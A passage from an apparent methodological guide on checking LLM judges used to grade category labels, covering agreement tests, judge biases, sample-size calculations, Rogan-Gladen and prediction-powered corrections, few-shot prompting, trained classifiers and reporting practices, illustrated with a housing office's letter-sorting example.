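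But a judge can pass and still favour one pipeline. Suppose the human verdicts in the 200-letter example are correct, and three experts each get 15% of verdicts wrong, independently and at the same rate for both pipelines. The judge gets 10% wrong on direct labels and 20% on summary-mediated ones, which is also 15% overall. The judge and each expert have an advantage probability of about 0.90 against each other, so the judge easily passes with a margin of 0.2, despite the 16-point difference in gaps.

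The judge would still be well within the margin if the test were run on summary-mediated labels alone. Its advantage probability would drop to 0.87, against 0.91 for each expert. The test counts how often the judge disagrees with the other annotators but not in which direction, so it doesn't show that the judge mostly errs by accepting wrong summary-mediated labels, while the experts' mistakes affect both pipelines equally.

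Averaging can also hide failures on part of a task. On SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries, none of the six models passed overall with a basic prompt. When Calderon and colleagues separated the ratings by the quality being rated, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

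A newer version by some of the same researchers, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), measures agreement differently. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares agreement within the human panel to agreement within the mixed one. It repeats this over resampled items. The model passes only if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that any loss of agreement in the mixed panel is smaller than 10% of the human panel's disagreement. If the human panel's Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60, for example, the results have to show that the mixed panel's is above 0.56. A model can therefore fail because the results are too uncertain, even if the mixed panel agreed at least as well as the human one.

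Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. On the one dataset that had real answers to check against, the test did well, passing eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

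They also show that a model can pass the pooled test but fail for particular groups of annotators. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when the panels drew on all the annotators, but only one passed in every group when the researchers ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups. A team could split its labels by pipeline in the same way. The team would still have to calculate the difference between the pipelines' gaps, since a judge can be too lenient with one pipeline and too strict with another while staying within the margin for both. Omar and colleagues also point out that no version of the test can detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

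### Results from larger audits

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. The judges compared pairs of chatbot responses, so the exact figures don't apply to category labels, but several findings are relevant to how to check a judge.

On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert verdicts, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain the whole gap. The best judge had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511, and if both figures came from the same verdicts, chance agreement would have to be 69%. Norman and colleagues describe the benchmark as evenly balanced between wins for each response and ties, which would make chance agreement much lower. Raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people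 called ties, and kappa presumably includes them, so part of the gap probably comes from judges handling ties badly.

The judges' rankings also changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. Kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences on MT-Bench moved judges many places. A high rank on a public leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work well with the housing codebook.

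Consistency is not much better as a guide to whether a judge is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the task (a reliability above 0.95), but both strongly favored responses in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen chose one of them 69% of the time. Similarly, a judge could wrongly accept the label Repairs for the tenant's letter ten times out of ten.

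Norman and colleagues report almost no verbosity bias, with correlations below 0.011 between verdicts and the difference in length. Soumik had found a strong preference for padded responses in one of the same models, Llama 3.3 70B. The two measures differ, because Soumik compared versions of the same response, while Norman and colleagues correlated length with verdicts across responses that also differed in quality. As with pipelines, the judge's correlation needs to be compared with a human one, which Norman and colleagues don't report. If people preferred the shorter responses in this set, a correlation of zero would mean the judge was biased towards length.

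High agreement is least informative when bad items are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in grammaticality. The human majority judged 5.5% of the pairs to be bad. The models agreed with that majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%), but a checker that flagged nothing would have agreed on 94.5%. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, while a single person caught 47%. If a pipeline is 95% accurate, a judge with the same weakness would agree with humans on most items and still miss most of the pipeline's errors.

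A result from one set of texts may also not hold for another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 11 judges graded essays from two collections, ENEM and ASAP. The judges' severity relative to human graders shifted between the two collections by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the researchers flagged five judges as behaving differently. They advise against assuming that an offset measured with one set of grading rules applies to another. They also recommend fixing the model version and rechecking it, because providers can change a hosted judge. The housing office would need a new comparison if it started sorting emails as well as letters.

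### How many letters and how many readings

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that researchers don't usually justify the size of their validation samples. For the difference in gaps, the calculation is short. For each letter, take the judge's verdict minus the human verdict on the summary-mediated label, and subtract the same quantity for the direct label. If v is the variance of the result across letters, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D at the usual 5% level requires about

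n = 7.84 × v / D²

In the 200-letter example, v is 0.28 if mistakes about the two labels are unrelated. That gives these sample sizes:

| True difference in gaps | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| 16 points | 86 |
| 10 points | 220 |
| 5 points | 880 |
| 3 points | 2,440 |

The alternative annotator test needs an estimated 50 to 100 items, and the newer version about 100. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that was better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. These estimates don't apply to detecting a difference in gaps. A hundred letters would be enough to detect a 16-point difference but would usually miss a 5-point difference, which could easily decide a close comparison between pipelines.

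Sometimes there are too few experts to read even a hundred texts. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for old programming languages such as COBOL. A small sample is better than none, but the report should include its interval. With 25 letters, the interval in the housing example would extend about 21 points on either side of the estimate, so a 16-point difference could be due to chance.

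The office can get a more precise estimate from the same number of readings by sampling only letters where the pipelines disagree. Both pipelines can label 10,000 letters cheaply, and finding the disagreements requires no human work. If the labels differ for 35% of the letters, annotators read a random sample from that 35%, and the office multiplies the difference in gaps there by 0.35. A difference of 46 points among those letters again gives 16 points overall. For the same 200 readings, the interval would be roughly half as wide as with a random sample of all letters. However, the office can't use this sample to measure either pipeline's accuracy, because it leaves out every letter that both got wrong in the same way.

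A sample of letters chosen because people find them difficult could miss many of the judge's errors. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.28 between how hard summaries were for people to judge and how hard they were for language models. Judges had relatively more trouble with consistency, and people with coherence. The tenant's letter could be left out of such a sample, because few people would hesitate over it once they had read its last paragraph and the borderline rule.

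The number of readings also depends on how much the annotators' work overlaps. The original alternative annotator test compares the judge with each person separately, so every annotator has to label a fair number of items that others also label. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each. This gave the separate tests so little power that the paper reported the judge's average advantage probability instead of a pass-or-fail result. Omar and colleagues designed their version of the test for this situation. It works without a record of who gave which label, and in their simulations it made little difference whether each annotator labelled one item or all of them. It still requires at least three human labels per item, so 100 letters require at least 300 readings.

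Measuring the difference in gaps requires less overlap between annotators, because one blind reading covers both labels of a letter and the annotator's strictness largely cancels out. It is still better to have two annotators read every letter. If that is too much work for the office, three annotators could all read the same 50 letters and divide the other 150 between them. That takes 300 readings instead of 400, and the shared letters show how often the annotators agree. The other 150 should be assigned at random, so that no one gets all the long letters or all the eviction cases.

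## Correcting accuracy figures that rest on a judge

Suppose the housing office's judge also assesses 10,000 more letters and accepts 72% of direct labels and 84% of summary-mediated ones, the same rates as in the sample of 200. People won't read all 10,000 letters, but the 200 blind readings show how often the judge is wrong, so the office can use them to correct both figures.

### Solving for the true accuracy

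As before, the judge's acceptance rate, p, depends on the pipeline's true accuracy θ and the judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀:

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues take this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. In the earlier example, which uses their illustrative error rates, the formula converts the acceptance rates of 80.4% and 72% back to the true accuracies of 84% and 70%.

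The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to fit, and the formula works only when it is above 0. The formula also assumes that the human verdicts are correct, so it can't make up for a rule missing from the codebook.

### One correction for two pipelines

The formula recovered both accuracies in that example because the judge had the same error rates for both pipelines. The office's judge doesn't. It has a sensitivity of 0.919 and a specificity of 0.846 on direct labels, and 0.957 and 0.433 on summary-mediated ones. The corrected figures depend heavily on which human verdicts the office uses to estimate these rates:

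| Source of the error rates | Direct | Summary-mediated | Summary minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72% | 84% | +12 points |
| Both pipelines pooled (q₁ = 0.9375, q₀ = 0.625) | 61% | 83% | +21 |
| Direct labels only | 74% | 90% | +16 |
| Summary-mediated labels only | 39% | 70% | +31 |
| Each pipeline separately | 74% | 70% | −4 |

Pooling makes the false lead of the summary pipeline almost twice as large. The algebra shows why. If both pipelines share the same q₀ and q₁, subtracting one corrected accuracy from the other leaves

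θ_S − θ_D = (p_S − p_D) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so a shared correction always enlarges the judge's gap without changing its direction. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every pipeline, so it can't remove a pipeline artefact caused by differences in those rates. The office therefore needs human verdicts on labels from every pipeline it compares.

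Fiedler found the same failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to multiple-choice questions with known answers. On mathematics, each judge had a fairly similar Youden's index for both models. On biology, Mistral Large had an index of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other judge had 0.18 and 0.53. Mistral's interval for Gemma included zero, so it may have judged those answers no better than chance. Applying the same correction to both models on biology gave, with high confidence, a negative difference between them when the true difference was positive.

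In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in the index made the shared correction worse than no correction. He recommends reporting each model's index and the difference between the two, with intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing a correction, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The indices in the housing example, 0.77 and 0.39, are further apart than those in either biology comparison.

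Sharing error rates between pipelines is safer within groups of labels on which the judge makes errors at similar rates. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for each group, such as short and long responses, correcting each group's accuracy figure and then averaging the results. If the judge's leniency depended only on whether a category was broad, the office could correct broad and specific labels separately and use the same rates for both pipelines. It would still need human verdicts on labels from both pipelines to check this.

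### Uncertainty from a small human sample

The last row of the table looks better than it should. When p, q₀ and q₁ all come from the same 200 letters, the formula returns the human acceptance rate by pure algebra. The correction is useful only when p comes from many more letters, and then errors in q₀ and q₁ matter. For n letters with only a judge's verdict, and a human sample with m₁ fitting and m₀ unfitting labels, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as approximately

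[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Judging more letters shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human sample, and a weak judge increases all three by making the denominator smaller. For the summary-mediated labels, the office has only 60 unfitting labels to estimate specificity from, and the squared index is 0.15. The 95% interval is 70% plus or minus 11.5 points. If the office used only its 200 human verdicts, the interval would be plus or minus 6.4 points.

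In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but this is a special case. The judge has a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of the items, the share it would accept if every item were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 70%, the interval from 200 labels would be about 16 points wide.

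They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and they used a tenth of the votes to estimate its error rates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues give a condition for when the correction beats human verdicts alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to meet it when the true accuracy is 50%, and about 93% when the true accuracy is 90%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

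### Prediction-powered inference

The formula uses the human verdicts only to learn the judge's error rates, and ignores what they show directly about accuracy. Prediction-powered inference uses both. In its simplest form, the office takes the judge's acceptance rate over all the letters and adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the letters people have read:

θ = mean of J over all letters + mean of (H − J) over the letters people read

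The corrected accuracy is 72 + 2 = 74% for direct labels and 84 − 14 = 70% for summary-mediated ones. The office has to correct each pipeline separately, because a pooled correction would take the same 6 points off both, giving 66% and 78% and leaving the summary-mediated labels with the same false 12-point lead.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction. In the housing example the difference is large where the judge is weak:

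| Method | Direct | Summary-mediated |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human verdicts alone | 74% ± 6.1 | 70% ± 6.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 74% ± 5.5 | 70% ± 11.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simplest form | 74% ± 4.5 | 70% ± 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 74% ± 4.1 | 70% ± 5.6 |

The method can also correct the gap between the pipelines. The corrected gap is the judge's gap minus the difference in gaps, 12 − 16 = −4 points, with an interval from about −11 to +3 if mistakes about the two labels are unrelated. Human verdicts alone gave an interval from −13 to +5. The 10,000 extra letters therefore narrow the interval only a little, and the office still can't tell which pipeline is better.

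*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, describes two cases in which human labels alone do better: the model isn't good enough, or there are too few unlabelled items. Both can easily happen. With 200 further letters instead of 10,000, the simplest form of the method would give direct labels an interval of plus or minus 7.6 points, wider than the 6.1 from human verdicts alone. Even with plenty of letters, the method helps only if the variance of H − J is smaller than the variance of H. The judge in this reference's opening example, which agreed with a human on 82 of 100 labels, narrowly fails this condition, because the variance of H − J is 0.17 and that of H is 0.16.

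A weight on the judge's verdicts solves most of this:

θ = mean of H + λ × (judge's mean on the other letters − judge's mean on the letters people read)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the estimate takes its simplest form, with the two sets of letters kept separate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge, and that a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the best λ rises with the covariance between the judge's and people's labels and falls as the judge's labels vary more. Here the best λ is about 0.72 for direct labels and 0.60 for summary-mediated ones. Chen and colleagues' proof of unbiasedness requires λ to be independent of the human labels, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply when an office estimates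 λ from its own 200 readings.

The older formula can still work when the human verdicts come from a batch with a different accuracy. Suppose the office reuses verdicts from a batch in which only half of the summary-mediated labels fitted, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference would then put the current accuracy at 58%, while the formula would still give 70%. Lee and colleagues found the same in a simulation where accuracy differed between the two sets. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice with a fresh random sample, but the formula is safer with an old sample, or one that deliberately includes extra unfitting labels, provided the judge's error rates are stable.

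### How many human reviews a judge saves

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns this reasoning into a sample-size calculation. Let n* be the number of human reviews a study would need without a judge, N the total number of items the judge rates, and R² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge. Rearranging the paper's variance equation gives the number of human reviews needed for the same precision:

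n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, 65 human reviews are enough with 2,000 judge ratings. However many items the judge rates, the number of human reviews needed, n, never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. A poor judge saves very few human reviews. If n* is 100 and R² is 0.1, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the number needed from 95 to 92.

An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for many judges. In the housing example, it is 0.56 for direct labels and 0.24 for summary-mediated ones. With the judge rating 10,000 letters, the office would need about 181 human readings for the direct labels and 308 for the summary-mediated ones to match the precision of 400 human readings alone. One blind reading of a letter covers both labels, so the office would need to read about 308 letters in total, and using the judge would reduce its reading by less than a quarter.

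The calculation also depends on a pilot study to estimate R². If the pilot estimate is 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, the study with 65 reviews needed about 105. Reading more of the items that the judge predicts badly helps only a little. In the paper, the savings are up to 12.9% when R² is 0.8 for one group of items and 0.1 for the other, and barely 2% when it is 0.6 and 0.3.

### Human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt

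A better judge needs less correction, so the office might spend some of its human readings on improving the judge. The best recent test comes from search. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade how relevant documents were to a search topic, with and without examples that professional assessors had graded for the same topic. They also had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs per topic, which graded the documents by matching words and phrases. The table shows agreement with the assessors (Krippendorff's alpha) on documents that weren't among the examples:

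| Collection | Sonnet, no examples | Sonnet, 16 | Sonnet, 64 | Programs, no examples | Programs, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.559 | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.613 | 0.756 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.496 | 0.531 | 0.638 | 0.483 | 0.649 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.635 | 0.713 | 0.767 | 0.653 | 0.750 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.542 | 0.591 | 0.647 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.538 | 0.604 | 0.665 | 0.490 | 0.607 |
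| Robust04 | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.491 | 0.392 | 0.424 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.626 |

Sixteen examples helped Sonnet on all five Deep Learning collections, which have short passages and queries. They made no difference on the last two, which have long documents and a written description of what counts as relevant. This suggests that examples may not help the housing office, whose letters are long and whose codebook already defines its categories, though two collections are limited evidence.

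The choice of examples mattered more than their number. For the programs, four examples, one per grade, gave more than half the gain from sixteen. Three examples from the top of a keyword ranking gave almost none, probably because they didn't cover all the grades. But choosing one example per grade requires knowing the grades beforehand, so Agichtein and colleagues present their results as a measure of how much examples can help. An office could get close to this result by choosing from letters it has already read.

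Examples didn't remove the judge's leniency either. On the 2021 collection, Sonnet with 16 examples still graded documents too high by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 of a grade, depending on whether it graded them in a list or one at a time. The examples also did little to improve rankings of search systems. The rank correlation with the assessors' ranking stayed at 0.940 on the 2020 collection and rose from 0.901 to 0.916 on the 2021 collection.

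In tests by Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), reported in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, giving older and mostly smaller models eight examples per topic had mixed results. The examples lowered one model's alpha from 0.49 to 0.32 with one prompt and raised it from 0.33 to 0.47 with another. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, a judge became much more lenient when three of its four examples were acceptances, so a team should measure the effect of its examples before relying on them.

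Giving the judge sixteen examples for each of thirty categories also takes 480 readings, more than the 308 that the office needs for a precise correction. The office can't reuse those letters to estimate the judge's error rates, because the judge has seen the answers. For a single comparison of two pipelines, the readings are better used for the correction, but examples make more sense for a judge that the office will use for years.

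### Small classifiers trained as judges

Gienapp and colleagues replace the LLM judge with a separate small classifier for each search topic. They train each classifier on 64 to 256 judgments by a single assessor, deliberately fitting it to that person's idea of relevance. On the Deep Learning 2020 collection, the classifiers' alpha was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for prompted LLMs. The approach also avoids having the same LLM both produce and judge the results.

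Those alphas are probably too high. Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement on the complete set of labels, which apparently included the documents they had used for training. Agichtein and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier and tested it on other documents. On the same collection, its alpha was 0.53 with 64 labels per topic chosen by keyword ranking, and 0.54 with 16 labels chosen by grade. On Robust04, the alpha with 16 labels chosen by grade was only 0.13. There, 3.5% of the test documents were relevant, compared with more than half of the training examples, and the classifier learned to label far too many documents relevant. The gap between the two studies is wide, but the comparison is rough because they used different training settings and slightly different versions of alpha.

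Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 judged documents per topic. At that rate, thirty categories would take 3,000 to 6,000 readings. Reading a random sample of 3,000 letters would give each pipeline's accuracy to within about two points without a judge. A trained judge might suit an office that has years of carefully checked labels for a few common categories. The office would have to keep that judge out of its labelling pipelines, as Gienapp and colleagues insist for search systems, and retrain it whenever a category's definition changed.

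### What a report should disclose

Readers can check these corrections only if the report includes enough detail. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge, grouped into five cards: context, evaluation criteria, prototyping, pipeline and evaluation. The questions are intended for three uses, including data labelling. They come from a review of the literature, so there is no evidence yet that answering them improves evaluations, but many of them address problems that have come up with the housing office's judge.

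The cards are for reporting where the cases came from and what they leave out, how the team chose and validated its criteria, and the full prompt. They also cover the model's version, settings and date of access, and how the team turned the judge's output into a score, for example where it set the cut-off on a five-point scale or how it treated failed calls. A team should list the other models and prompts it tried and explain why it stopped.

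To compare pipelines, readers most need the report to break down its results. An overall correlation with human ratings is the usual evidence that a judge works, but it would have hidden every fault in the office's judge. The cards don't specify how to break the results down. For category labels, a report should state what text the labeller and the judge each read, how the team sampled the items for human annotation, and whether the annotators worked blind.

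It should also print four counts for every pipeline in one small table: the labels accepted by both the judge and the human, by only the judge, by only the human, and by neither. With these counts and the judge's acceptance rate on the remaining items, readers can work out the sensitivity, the specificity and either correction, and can see whether the authors pooled error rates that should be separate. Readers also need the verdicts for each item to calculate intervals for comparisons.
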